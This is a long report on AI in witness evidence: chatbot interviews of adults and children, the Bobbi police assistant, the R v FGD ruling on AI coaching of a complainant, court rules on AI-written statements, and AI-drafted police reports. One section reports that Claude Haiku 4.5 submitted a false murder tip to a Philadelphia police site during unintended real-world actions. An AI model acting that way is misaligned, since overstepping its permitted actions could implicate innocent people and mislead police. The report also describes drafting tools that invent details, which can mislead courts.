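Both early accounts helped. Recalling an event soon after it happens strengthens the memory, and typing seems to have worked about as well as talking. The ChatCharlie group's small lead over the in-person group was not statistically significant, and Dando and Adam acknowledge that their sample may be too small to show that the two methods are equally good. When asked specific questions in the later interview, the ChatCharlie group gave more correct details than the in-person group but also made more errors,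 about four per person compared with two.

The article is inconsistent about invented details. According to its text, both groups that gave an early account invented fewer details than the group that did not, but the averages in its table show the opposite. The table is probably right, because its totals match the sum of the figures for each interview phase in *Chatbots and the Initial Account Interview for Gathering Eyewitness Information* (Adam, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the same experiment. The numbers are small and do not affect the gain in correct recall, but the experiment gives no good reason to think that an early account stops witnesses from inventing details.

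Adam's thesis also reproduces the chatbot's whole script. ChatCharlie ran on a survey platform and generated no text of its own. It told people not to guess, asked them to type everything they remembered, then asked whether they had anything to add. Next, it asked fixed questions about each person they had seen, such as what the person was wearing. The answers affected only simple choices, such as repeating the questions for a witness who reported two people. After the first account, it replied "Thank you, that is really helpful" whatever the witness had written.

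ChatCharlie could therefore neither confirm a false detail nor make one up. It resembled the scripted chatbot in the robbery experiment, except that its questions contained nothing false. Scripted questions can still mislead a witness, but an officer can check them before the interview. An officer can't do that when an LLM writes its own questions as it goes. If the LLM hallucinated a car and asked about it, the survey result suggests that the question alone could distort the witness's memory.

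The two experiments also measured different things. Chan and colleagues counted the false details that people accepted. Dando and Adam mostly counted the correct details that people recalled, and nobody tried to mislead their participants during the week. Both results could apply to the same witness, who might remember a dozen more true details because she gave an early account and still come to believe she saw a car that was mentioned only in a later question. Similarly, Gomes and colleagues found that their digital interview improved recall but did not protect people from being misled by a false news report.

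Giving an early account might also make a witness less able to recognise the robber at a lineup, because describing a face in words sometimes makes it harder to recognise later, an effect called verbal overshadowing. ChatCharlie prompts witnesses to describe each person's face, but the experiment did not include a lineup. Police who expect to hold one would need to know whether the chatbot's questions have this effect.

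### Follow-up questions in the witness's own words

One weakness of a script is that it cannot follow up an unexpected answer. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting victim and witness statement*, tested a chatbot that could. It used part of the cognitive interview, asking people to picture the scene again and report everything, then picked out key words from their answers and asked about them. If someone mentioned a man called Mike, it would reply, "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike." The chatbot used older language software that recognised names and other key words, not an LLM that could compose any reply.

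In the experiment, 127 people watched a short film of a man sexually harassing a woman at work and then reported it online as if it had happened to them. People using the adaptive chatbot gave an average of 17.9 correct items, compared with 16.7 for a questionnaire, 15.8 for a chatbot with general follow-up questions, and 14.2 for a single request to describe everything. Only the difference between the adaptive chatbot and the single request was significant in the standard test. The gain was clearer for extra descriptive details, such as a person's appearance. People gave an average of 4.1 of these with the adaptive chatbot and two or fewer with the other methods.

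People who used the adaptive chatbot gave about 1.5 incorrect details each, no more than people who used the basic chatbot or the questionnaire. This suggests that a system can follow up on an answer without adding false information if it sticks to what the witness has said. But repeating a witness's words can change their meaning. If the robbery victim types that she *thinks* the man had a knife, "Tell me more about the knife" treats her guess as a fact. "You said you think he had a knife. What did you see?" keeps her doubt.

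The experiment did not include a human interviewer or test anyone's memory later. It was also not independent. The company All Turtles paid for it on behalf of Spot, a harassment-reporting chatbot that one of the researchers had helped create. The team declared the conflict of interest and registered the study in advance, but an outside group should repeat it.

### Avatars that people operated

Before LLMs, psychologists asked whether witnesses remember better without a human face in front of them. Holding eye contact and reading an interviewer's expression take attention that a witness could use for remembering. In *Look into my eyes*, Hsu, Gross and colleagues (2023) tested this with animated interviewers in two experiments with about 200 adults. A hidden person controlled the avatar and spoke for it, so neither experiment tested AI questioning.

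The adults watched a five-minute film about a lost girl and described it either a day or six weeks later. They remembered about as much with a human-looking avatar as with a human interviewer. When the avatar had no face, they volunteered more correct details but also more wrong ones. People who believed a computer was running the avatar were more accurate, but telling people this in a second experiment made no difference. Perhaps the people who formed that belief on their own already differed from the others.

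The earlier studies that Hsu and colleagues review also had mixed results. Children in one study gave more accurate free accounts to an avatar but did no better on specific questions, while adults in another did better only on specific questions. Removing the human face may help a little, but the effect is not consistent enough to make up for bad questions.

### LLMs as interviewers of children

An LLM interviewing a child has to stay neutral and also choose a good question after each answer. Sun and colleagues compared ChatGPT-3.5, which interviewed 40 children, with untrained university students, who interviewed another 38. In the ChatGPT group, an assistant typed each child's answers into ChatGPT and read its next question aloud, so these children heard a human voice throughout.

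ChatGPT and the students were both told to try to always use open questions, but 63% of ChatGPT's questions and 58% of the students' were closed, meaning that they called for a yes or no or offered a choice. Only one of ChatGPT's 435 questions was fully open. Sun and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT competently followed good practice, which seems generous. They also counted focused questions, which begin with words such as "what" and "when", as recommended, and these made up almost all of ChatGPT's recommended questions.

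ChatGPT was more efficient than the students. It asked about 11 questions per child, while they asked 23, and the children gave it slightly more distinct correct details (8.5 against 7.5), though the difference was not significant. It also drew fewer false details in total, but not fewer per question, so its advantage came mainly from asking fewer questions. In both groups, the children reported only about a tenth of what the films contained. An investigator might prefer an interviewer who keeps asking and learns more, as long as the extra questions are good.

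The experiment also shows that answers to good questions still need checking. Recommended questions drew more correct details than the others, but also more incorrect ones, because the children said more. Roughly one detail in ten was wrong with either type of question.

*Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with professionals in two tests. The first used simulated children, programmed to respond to good and bad questions roughly as real children do. Each held nine facts about what had happened. The human interviewers were clinical psychologists, police officers and students, some of whom had received feedback on earlier practice interviews.

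Only a third of GPT-4's questions were of a recommended type, compared with 71% for professionals who had received feedback. GPT-4 uncovered an average of 1.6 of the nine facts, while these professionals uncovered 5.4. Professionals without feedback uncovered 3.1, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, so the feedback probably mattered as much as being a professional.

The simulated children often changed the subject, and GPT-4 went along with them. When one mentioned an animated film, GPT-4 asked how the child felt when watching it, and the conversation moved on to penguins. It also tended to drop a topic if a child said "I don't know". The simulated children gave it few wrong details, but it had little chance to collect wrong details about abuse while it was talking about cartoons. GPT-4 also asked one child whether a teacher ever touched them during football, despite an instruction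 never to ask leading questions.

In the second test, GPT-4 and the human participants read excerpts from real interviews and wrote the next question. Given the same instructions, GPT-4 wrote open invitations 10% of the time and people with a psychology background 5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote GPT-4's instructions to include more examples and less explanation. Its share of open invitations rose to 68%, and its share of questions offering options or a yes-or-no answer fell from 33% to 4%.

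That is a large gain from a change of wording, but the comparison makes GPT-4 look better than it should. The humans did not get revised instructions, and the psychologists were online volunteers rather than specialist interviewers. The researchers also left out of the scoring suggestive questions, which are the most likely to damage a child's account, because judging them requires the wider context of the interview.

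GPT-4 was also inconsistent. The researchers ran each excerpt 30 times, and even with the better instructions, only about 72% of its questions for a typical excerpt were of the same type. A police force could therefore approve a chatbot after seeing it ask an open question in a single test, and the chatbot could then ask a child a closed one at the same point in the interview. The contrast between the two tests also suggests a more modest use for LLMs, in which the model proposes a question and a trained interviewer decides whether to ask it.

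### From volunteers to real witnesses

Every participant in these experiments knew that nothing depended on their answers. A robbery victim experienced the crime herself, was probably frightened, and may have to repeat her account in court. She could remember the main events better than a volunteer remembers a silent film, and she may take more care before agreeing with a suggestion. But she also has more reason to believe a police chatbot that refers to "the evidence", because the police may actually have evidence.

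Suggestion can also distort people's memories of their own lives. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of eight studies, covering 423 people, in which researchers tried to convince participants that they had experienced an invented event. About 30% formed a false memory. The rate rose to 46% when the researchers used personal information, asked people to imagine the event and showed no photograph of it. These suggestions were more elaborate than a passing question about a car, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a police interview, but they are evidence that the risk isn't limited to people who watch films.

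There is much less evidence about vulnerable witnesses. Milne and May call the effects on children, trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities an "urgent unknown". The children in Sun and colleagues' experiment were cooperative and had just watched a harmless scene. Reluctant children were only simulated, and GPT-4 handled those simulations poorly.

Older adults may do better in typed interviews than many people expect. In another of Adam's experiments, a human interviewer typed questions about a filmed crime to 82 adults. Those over 55 recalled 63% of the details, compared with 47% for those under 30, and made no more errors than the younger group. But the older participants had volunteered for an online study and were comfortable using a keyboard, which is not true of every older victim.

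The experiments also followed participants for no more than a week after a chatbot interview, but a witness in the Crown Court may wait most of a year for the trial. In that time she may reread her statement, talk to other witnesses or discuss the case with other chatbots, any of which could strengthen a false detail or introduce another.

Sun and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Järvilehto and colleagues used GPT-4, so their results are a poor guide to what the best current systems can do. Newer models would probably follow interviewing instructions better and ask fewer rambling questions. The robbery experiment depends much less on the model's skill, because GPT-4 did what the researchers asked and the weakness was in human memory. A newer model with the same instructions might be more convincing.

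## What happens when a victim or witness tells a chatbot first?

The first account of a crime may go to a chatbot that was not designed to take evidence. A victim might type it into an assistant on a police website, her employer's reporting service or the general chatbot on her phone. The conversation can get her help sooner, but it also leaves an early account that lawyers may later compare with her testimony.

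### Bobbi, the police assistant

In November 2025 Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched Bobbi, an automated assistant that answers typed questions on non-emergency matters, to free call handlers for urgent work. Chief Superintendent Simon Dodds said it was not unusual to receive 5,000 calls in 24 hours, according to City AM's *AI to answer your 101 calls, leaving 999 calls to humans*.

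Unlike ChatCharlie, Bobbi does not interview witnesses. Euronews' *Meet Bobbi* (2025) explains that people cannot use Bobbi to report a crime or in place of the 999 emergency line. If Bobbi cannot answer a question, or the user asks for a person, a human operator takes over the chat. The Windsor Express (2025) reports that the forces supplied all the information Bobbi uses and that their call handlers work from the same material.

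*“Bobbi” Six Months On*, published by Salesforce, whose platform runs the assistant, describes a chatbot that draws on 91 approved articles, cannot search the internet and limits each answer to 350 words. These restrictions should reduce hallucinations about police procedure, but they don't affect what people tell it. Bobbi does not take crime reports, but a 16-year-old boy in effect made one when he told it that his father was making threats at home. He typed because his father might have overheard a phone call. Bobbi flagged the danger to a human supervisor and offered the boy a live chat with an operator, who sent officers.

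Salesforce reports that Bobbi handled about 200 conversations a day and completed about 45% of them without a person. Users rated it 4.6 out of 5. Bobbi identified at least one "high-harm" offence every day, and an average of two cases a day of violence against women and girls, or about 1% of conversations. Salesforce also estimates that Bobbi saves 3,266 working hours a year by handling the equivalent of 14,000 contacts (about 14 minutes each). But 200 conversations a day would be 73,000 a year, and Salesforce does not explain the difference.

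These are a vendor's figures, and there appears to be no independent evaluation. They also omit the number of people Bobbi failed to recognise as being in danger. The forces could estimate this by having staff read a random sample of the roughly 33,000 conversations that Bobbi completes alone each year. If staff read 1,000 and found five missed cases, that would suggest about 160 missed cases a year.

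### Easier to tell, easier to miss

The best argument for a chatbot at intake is that some people will never call the police. Salesforce describes a mother who did not know whether her son's problems at school amounted to a crime and did not want to bother the police by calling. She asked the chatbot, Bobbi, which explained what would count as a criminal matter and how to report it, and she later sent the forces a handwritten note of thanks. She could ask Bobbi at any hour, without having to explain herself to an officer.

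The same conversation could have gone badly. If an assistant wrongly told a victim that what happened to her was not a crime, she might never report it, and nobody at the police station would know. Call handlers make this mistake too, but they can hear whispering, slurred speech or a man shouting in another room. A text assistant has only the words, and someone whose partner checks her phone may choose words that look harmless. A woman who asks how to change the locks on a shared house could have a question about property law, or she could be planning to leave a violent man.

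In 2016 Adam Miner and colleagues told four phone assistants, including Apple's Siri, "I was raped", and only Microsoft's Cortana gave the number of a sexual assault hotline. None recognised "I was beaten up by my husband" as a cause for concern. Current LLMs are far better at understanding such direct statements, so the indirect question about the locks is now the more useful test.

Comforting a distressed victim can conflict with staying neutral. A victim who gets a cold reply may give up, but University of Oxford research found that warmer chatbots agreed more often with users' false beliefs. An assistant can be kind without taking a position on the facts, for example by saying "I'm sorry you're going through this. Are you safe now?" If it instead says "What he did to you was a serious assault", it suggests an account of what happened that the victim may repeat to the police.

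Bobbi also answers in several languages, which matters to people who could not explain a crime in English over the phone. Salesforce gives no error rates by language. Translation can add facts the speaker never supplied. Turkish, for example, uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so software that translates a Turkish speaker's report of a robbery has to choose one. If it chooses "he", the first police record describes a male robber, even if the victim never specified the robber's sex. Police need to keep the victim's original words alongside the translation.

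Voice systems in the United States do more than Bobbi. By 2025, more than a dozen American emergency dispatch centres had used an assistant from the startup Aurelian to answer non-emergency calls. It takes details of matters such as a stolen wallet or a noisy neighbour and passes the caller to a person if it detects an emergency. Many police departments also accept online reports of minor crimes through a fixed form, which cannot detect that a reported "theft" involved a man pushing the victim to the ground. An LLM might detect this, but it might then ask a leading question about it.

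When a police assistant detects danger, someone also has to read the flag and act on it, at any hour. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, software listened to emergency medical calls and alerted dispatchers if it suspected a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers who received the alerts recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The software was good at spotting cardiac arrests, but its alerts did not reliably change what dispatchers did.

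### A false tip from an AI model

Police also need to know who or what is making a report. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the site treated the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

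The tip did not harm an investigation, but this was partly luck, because a spam filter looks for signs of junk and does not check whether a witness exists. A more convincing tip might have got through, and an innocent person named in it could have become a suspect. But a stricter filter might discard a real tip from someone who writes poor English or pastes in text from a translation tool.

Requiring everyone to prove their identity would stop some false reports but also deter witnesses who fear reprisals. Police can instead accept anonymous tips and limit how they act on them, as American law already requires to some extent. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an anonymous caller's claim that a young man at a bus stop had a gun did not by itself justify stopping and searching him. The rule was a response to callers who could not be held accountable, and it suits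 tips that no human wrote equally well. When a victim's report arrives as text, an officer can call the person back before treating it as a witness's account.

### Reporting to an employer or a support service

Spot, the workplace-reporting chatbot linked to the experiment by Minhas and colleagues, launched in 2018. It also based its questions on the cognitive interview. At the end, it produced a dated report that the user could keep or send to their employer, with or without their name.

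The dated report is useful as evidence. Someone harassed at work may wait months before complaining, and by then her employer may suggest that she invented the incident after a bad performance review. A report dated the evening of the incident makes that harder to argue. She can also save the report and take time to decide whether to send it, which a conversation with a manager doesn't allow.

The company-funded experiment supports the questioning method but did not test what happens to real reports. No published study appears to have examined whether employers investigated Spot's reports more often, or whether the people who made them fared better than those who went to a manager. Anonymous reports are also harder to investigate fairly, because the person accused may need to know who is complaining to answer the complaint.

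A support chatbot for victims may need to discuss shelter, medical care or a safe way to leave home, and a good supporter often tells the victim that she is believed. An investigator should not say that while taking her account. If one chatbot does both jobs, its reassurance becomes part of the questioning. A service could separate the two jobs by offering support without asking for a detailed account, and by telling the user before she starts what it will store and who can read it.

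### How a first account returns at trial

Suppose that a few minutes after the attack, the robbery victim tells a police chatbot that a tall man took her bag and that she could not see his face. At trial she describes a scar on his cheek. The prosecution could use her message to show that she complained immediately, before she had seen a lineup or talked to another witness. The defence would use it to ask how she came to remember the scar.

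In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets a jury treat a victim's earlier complaint as proof of what it describes if she testifies that she made it and that it is true. American federal courts are stricter about earlier statements that match a witness's testimony. Under Rule 801(d)(1)(B), such a statement can serve as proof if, for example, the other side accuses the witness of inventing her story. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court added that she must have made the statement before the alleged motive to lie arose, and the date on a chat could establish whether she did.

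Some rules make no provision for chatbots. In certain child abuse cases, Texas lets the first adult a child told about the offence testify to what the child said. A chatbot is not an adult, so if a child described the abuse to a chatbot first and a teacher later, the teacher would probably be the witness under this rule.

An early message can also make an honest witness look inconsistent. People leave things out when they are frightened or typing on a phone, and a witness who doesn't mention a weapon may not have been asked about one. A court therefore needs the questions as well as the answers. If the assistant stores only a summary such as "victim robbed by tall man", nobody can tell whether "tall" was the victim's word. When a human operator takes over from a chatbot, the police should keep both parts of the conversation. Under the code of practice on disclosure in England and Wales, police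 must already presume that records of emergency calls and earlier accounts by a complainant are likely to need disclosing to the defence.

### The rape trial halted over AI coaching

A rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, which led to the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026), showed the value of an early, recorded account. During cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant, who was the only prosecution witness, about where they had been at a particular time. The complainant went home, searched their cloud storage and returned the next day with screenshots of their movements. The defence then asked to see everything on the complainant's phone.

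Two documents on the phone summarised the complainant's account of the night, then listed 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with a suggested answer to each. The questions covered consent, physical evidence and the complainant's behaviour afterwards. When asked who had written them, the complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. The defence did not accept that an AI, rather than a person, was the author, but the appeal went ahead on the basis that an AI was.

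One passage promised to pull everything together so that the complainant could see "how strong and consistent your account actually is", which is confirming feedback. Combining scattered memories into one clear picture can also hide gaps that an honest witness would otherwise admit. The document was also considerate, warning that the material would be hard to go through and advising the complainant to have someone with them, so a person facing a trial alone would have had little reason to distrust it.

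The trial judge, a recorder (a part-time judge), decided that this was coaching and that no remedy could make the trial fair, so he stayed the case, stopping the prosecution. On appeal, prosecutors no longer disputed that the documents were a form of forbidden coaching, but they argued that the judge could have adjourned to let the defence investigate, started again with a new jury, or excluded the complainant's evidence. They said he could also have shown the jury the documents, let the defence question the complainant about them and given the jurors a strong warning.

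The defence replied that excluding the only witness would end the case anyway. It argued more persuasively that the suggested answers concerned the central part of the evidence, so no juror could work out how much those answers had influenced the complainant.

On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the stay and ordered a retrial. The complainant's main evidence was a video interview that police had recorded soon after the complaint, apparently years before the complainant used AI. There were also texts the complainant had sent to friends at the time. The AI could have affected only the answers in cross-examination, and the jury could compare those with the documents. The judges added that ordinary coaching happens in private, whereas there was a record of everything this AI "coach" had provided.

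The first reason is convincing. The second is weaker, because the court also acknowledged that nobody knew what the complainant had typed. A prompt asking for likely questions differs from one asking how to explain away a contradiction. The document also referred to checking in with the complainant "again", which suggests earlier exchanges. Two saved documents are a much less complete record than an interaction log, and the defence found them only because of a dispute about screenshots.

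The reasoning would also help much less if the conversation with AI had come first. If the complainant had discussed the events of the night with a chatbot before going to the police, the recorded interview might have included the chatbot's suggestions, and the jury would have had no account free of its influence to compare with the interview.

Bristows' *Witness coaching 2.0* calls this the first appellate decision on AI-generated coaching in criminal proceedings. The court told lawyers and police to firmly discourage all witnesses from using AI to prepare their evidence, and said that in an extreme case a judge might have to exclude the evidence. It also warned complainants in sexual cases that personal details they type into a chatbot may become public, and that using AI may give investigators a reason to look further into their online lives, even though police do not routinely search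 their phones.

### Coaching in England, preparation in America

The English ban comes from *R v Momodou* (2005). After serious disorder at an immigration detention centre run by Group 4, the company's lawyers arranged training for staff who were going to testify. The Court of Appeal held that training witnesses for criminal trials is prohibited, even one-to-one with a trainer who knows nothing about the case. Training may lead an honest witness to shift emphasis without noticing, and it will show a dishonest one what to improve. But the convictions stood, because the jury had heard about the training and the trial judge had strongly condemned it. The judges in *R v FGD* also relied on that part of the decision.

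Witnesses may still learn how a court works, which lawyers call familiarisation. Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026) describes this as teaching a witness about the process and how to give evidence effectively. Under *Momodou*, none of the material may resemble the case, and the organisers must keep records. The robbery victim may therefore ask where the defendant will sit and whether she can request a break, but she should not rehearse an answer about the street lighting.

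The prosecutor in an English criminal trial represents the state, so a complainant usually has no lawyer of their own and might understandably turn to a chatbot. An LLM can move from explaining procedure to discussing the events within a single reply. If a complainant asks what cross-examination is like, it may offer to practise, and then ask what happened to her. A court or victims' charity could provide a chatbot that answers questions about procedure and declines to discuss the events, which would probably do more good than a warning alone.

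American lawyers, by contrast, are expected to prepare their witnesses. In a 2023 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association confirmed that a lawyer may go over likely cross-examination questions, show the witness documents to refresh her memory, and suggest words that make her meaning clearer. The lawyer may not encourage false testimony. An American lawyer could therefore lawfully do much of what the AI documents did for the complainant in Lewes.

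Supporters of the American approach can point out that a nervous, truthful witness may look like a liar, and that preparation helps her explain herself. The other side can ask her how she prepared, and under Federal Rule of Evidence 612 a judge may order her to produce a document she used to refresh her memory before testifying. But the main protection against coaching is the lawyer's professional duty. A lawyer who breaches it can lose their licence, and a chatbot has no licence. A suggested answer can also distort a sincere witness's memory in the United States as easily as in England.

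### Rules for written statements in civil cases

In civil cases, a witness's main evidence is often a written statement, so it is tempting to let AI write it. Suppose a driver tells his solicitor that he thinks the traffic light was amber. An AI tool asked to tidy the sentence changes it to "The light was amber as I approached," which improves the grammar but removes his doubt.

In New South Wales, the Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23 bars witnesses and lawyers from using generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit or witness statement, and the document must state that they have not done so. In exceptional cases they can ask the court's permission to use it for an attachment. The note, reproduced in the District Court of NSW's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), took effect on 3 February 2025. The Local Court of NSW adopted it from 12 January 2026 under its own *Practice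 Note* (2025). UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) listed the note as under review in March 2026, and the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed it in May.

In England and Wales, an existing rule says that a statement should, where practicable, be in the witness's own words. The Business and Property Courts go further and discourage lawyers from asking leading questions when they prepare trial statements. In February 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, proposed a declaration for trial witness statements in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). The lawyer would confirm that nobody had used AI to generate the content, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence. Transcription and spelling checks would remain acceptable. The working group also noted that a statement written with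 AI could mislead unless lawyers have to keep notes or recordings of their interviews with witnesses.

Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reported in July that some respondents to the consultation worried that AI could reshape evidence in ways that are hard to see. Others thought cross-examination and the existing statement of truth were enough. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers objected that a declaration would make lawyers less efficient and lead to side disputes about compliance, according to Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements “would reduce efficiency”*. The objection about side disputes has some force, since each side would have a reason to accuse the other of breaking the rule.

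The final report, published in October 2026, kept the declaration but changed its wording. A witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use” to court* (2026) reports that the working group said it cared about the result, not which tool the witness used. Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) reports that the group decided against making parties ask permission before using AI. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to turn these recommendations into rules.

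Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that "influenced" could cover even routine research and preparation. Witnesses also may not know whether AI influenced their statements. The driver can say truthfully whether software wrote his statement. But if he discussed the accident with a chatbot a month earlier and it mentioned an amber light, he may now remember one and sign the declaration in good faith. He could answer much more reliably if asked only whether he had discussed the events with an AI system and whether he still had the conversation.

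The proposed declaration would not apply in criminal courts. In *R v FGD*, the Court of Appeal suggested that police chiefs, the CPS and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate AI in those courts, because it expected more similar cases.

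## How well does AI write witness statements and police reports?

AI tools can now draft witness statements, which officers write for witnesses to sign, and police reports, in which officers describe what they themselves saw and did. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) reports that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use such tools, and News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026) reports their use in several New Jersey towns.

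### From the recording to the signature

Suppose the robbery victim describes the attack to an officer over a video link. Software transcribes the audio, and an LLM turns the transcript into a draft statement. The officer edits the draft, and the victim reads and signs it. Different errors can enter at each step:

| Step | Errors that can enter | What would reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A bruise or gesture that nobody mentions aloud is missing from the audio | Video, photographs or the officer's notes |
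| Transcript | Misheard words, background voices, words given to the wrong speaker | The audio |
| LLM draft | Invented details, omissions, a changed order of events, lost doubt | The transcript |
| Officer's edits | Errors the officer adds or overlooks | The earlier drafts and the audio |
| Signature | A detail the witness accepts but never gave | The audio |

An officer who checks the draft only against the transcript will miss the transcription software's errors, because both documents contain them. The recording is therefore the most useful thing to keep, although even a good recording won't show what the victim would have said if asked a better question.

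### Hertfordshire's trial with domestic abuse victims

*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025), from the Open University, is the fullest public evaluation of an AI tool for witness statements. It examined the first version of ADA, which Hertfordshire Constabulary tried on video interviews with victims of domestic abuse in non-urgent cases. After each interview, ADA drafted the MG11 witness statement in two or three minutes. It also drafted a risk assessment and a handover summary.

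The trial was on hold when the researchers arrived, so they had little data. They interviewed three officers who had used ADA, along with managers, technical staff and the developer. They also compared 14 AI statements with eight that officers had written. These statements came from test interviews or closed cases, and none had gone through the courts.

The AI statements averaged 3.9 grammatical errors, against 8.8 in the officers' statements. They also had shorter sentences, but their longer words made them harder to read. On a standard readability scale, where 60 to 70 is plain English, the AI statements scored 53 and the officers' scored 63. Software that classifies writing styles labelled the AI statements "academic prose" six times as often as the officers'. One officer found the word "insidious" in a draft and knew that the witness had not used it.

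A witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, so even one unnatural word can cause problems. If a robbery victim signs a statement about an "insidious" threat but speaks quite differently in court, the defence can question who wrote it.

The invented details were more serious. Besides the invented description of a woman's height and hair, the trial's error log lists a draft that gave a man a "stocky build" and a "known history of violence", neither of which came from the interview. Another draft timed a threat at around 18:00 when the witness had given no time. A third added that the weather was clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view.

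That last addition could do particular harm. When an identification is disputed, courts in England and Wales consider how well the witness could see, and officers learn to cover this in statements. A prosecutor who read the draft would think the officer had asked about the view and received a reassuring answer.

The developers fixed many early faults. In one transcript, the name of an Indian politician had appeared for no reason, and the software had replaced swear words with asterisks. Some of the fixes caused new errors. ADA also included people in statements who had nothing to do with the offence, such as a new partner the victim had mentioned in passing, and it sometimes put events in the wrong order.

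### Two statements from one interview

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird print parts of two statements from the same interview, one written by ADA and one by an officer, both disguised to protect the victim. In ADA's version, a man took the victim's phone from her hand and disconnected her emergency call. In the officer's version, he knocked the phone out of her hand. The officer gave the exact dates of two incidents, which ADA described only as "a Sunday morning" and "a particular Saturday night".

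The versions also differ on what may be the main allegation. ADA wrote that the man assaulted the victim "by attempting to strangle me". The officer wrote that the man pinned her down with his hands around her neck but did not squeeze, and that she had no trouble breathing. Intentional strangulation has been a separate offence in England and Wales since 2022, so a prosecutor's choice of charge could depend on which statement they read.

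The officer's version may also be wrong, since officers misremember and tidy up what people tell them. Only the interview could show whether the man took the phone or knocked it away, and the evaluation does not reproduce it. A fair test would compare both statements with the recording and count the errors in each. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's readability scores don't measure accuracy, since a false sentence can be easy to read.

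### More time, and more to disclose

The force's figures suggest that ADA slowed officers down, although most of those who used it thought it sped up their work. When an interview led to a criminal investigation, the call took six minutes longer with ADA and the paperwork took 48 minutes longer. For other calls, the increases were two and 12 minutes respectively. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimate that ADA added an average of 18.5 minutes per incident, or between 43 and 67 minutes per shift.

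These figures come from only a small number of ADA calls, and some of the extra time must have gone into helping to develop the tool, which officers were doing as they used it. The benefits also varied between officers. One with dyslexia reported a "huge" saving, while a skilled writer could spend longer repairing a disjointed draft than writing a new one. Officers agreed that only experienced colleagues should use ADA, because they know what evidence a statement needs. But experienced officers tend to write good statements already, so they may gain the least from the tool.

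ADA also created work for other people. In England and Wales, police have to list relevant material that they don't plan to use in evidence, and prosecutors decide what the defence should see. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expect at least three additional documents per case, including the first transcript and any amended version. The officer has to tell the CPS about each one and may have to remove private information before supplying it, and the CPS would then have more to read. A trial that measures only the time until the victim signs will not count this extra work.

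The tool changed the interviews too. Some officers said they could look at the victim and think about their next question because they no longer had to type. One rearranged the questions to match the order of the statement, an approach colleagues feared could become robotic. Officers also had to mention visible injuries aloud so that the audio would include them. One gave the example of telling a victim that she had a bruise, asking how it happened, and then asking, "Is that from the offender?" The last question suggests an answer, and the officer could have left it out.

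Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that the first version of ADA had not proved its worth, but they supported testing a second. Better models have appeared since then and would probably write more naturally and invent less. But a model working from audio would still miss a bruise that nobody mentioned, and the police would still have to deal with its drafts.

### Draft One in the United States

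Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, is among the best-known American tools for drafting police reports. It turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a first-person report and leaves prompts where the officer needs to add or confirm something. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has suggested it could free up a quarter of an officer's time, according to Techdirt's *axon*, a collection of critical articles about the company.

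*No man's hand* (2024), by Adams, Barter and colleagues, describes the best test of the promised time saving, a randomised trial with 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Some officers wrote reports with Draft One and others wrote them as usual. Across 755 reports, the tool made no significant difference to writing time. Adams and colleagues suggest that officers already used templates and stock phrases for routine incidents, so there was less typing to save. Officers also have to read and correct the draft.

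The trial took place in one department with an early version of Draft One, so it doesn't rule out time savings in other departments or with later versions. But random assignment makes it much more informative than the impressions of enthusiastic users. A police sergeant in Oklahoma City told the Associated Press in 2024 that Draft One had taken eight seconds to produce a report that would have taken him 30 to 45 minutes, but he was comparing the software's time to write a draft with his own time to write a finished report. In Heber City, Utah, a sergeant estimated in early 2026 that AI was saving him six to eight hours a week. He may be right, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether he was also handling simpler cases or writing shorter reports.

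Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for about three months and decided not to adopt it. Alaska Public Media reported in 2025 that the department had hoped to save significant time but did not, partly because officers had to check each report. The software also missed things that officers had seen but not said aloud.

Accuracy has received less independent testing than speed. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird report that a study by Axon, the vendor of Draft One, found better terminology and coherence in the tool's reports and similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity. A vendor's study of its own product deserves some caution, and a coherent report can still be wrong about what happened. In 2024 prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police not to send them AI-written reports, citing as an example one that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

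In the best-known mistake, an AI-written police report from Heber City said an officer had turned into a frog, because the body camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. That error was too absurd to lead to a charge, but the same fault could have produced a believable but false report if the film had been a crime drama in which a character mentioned a gun.

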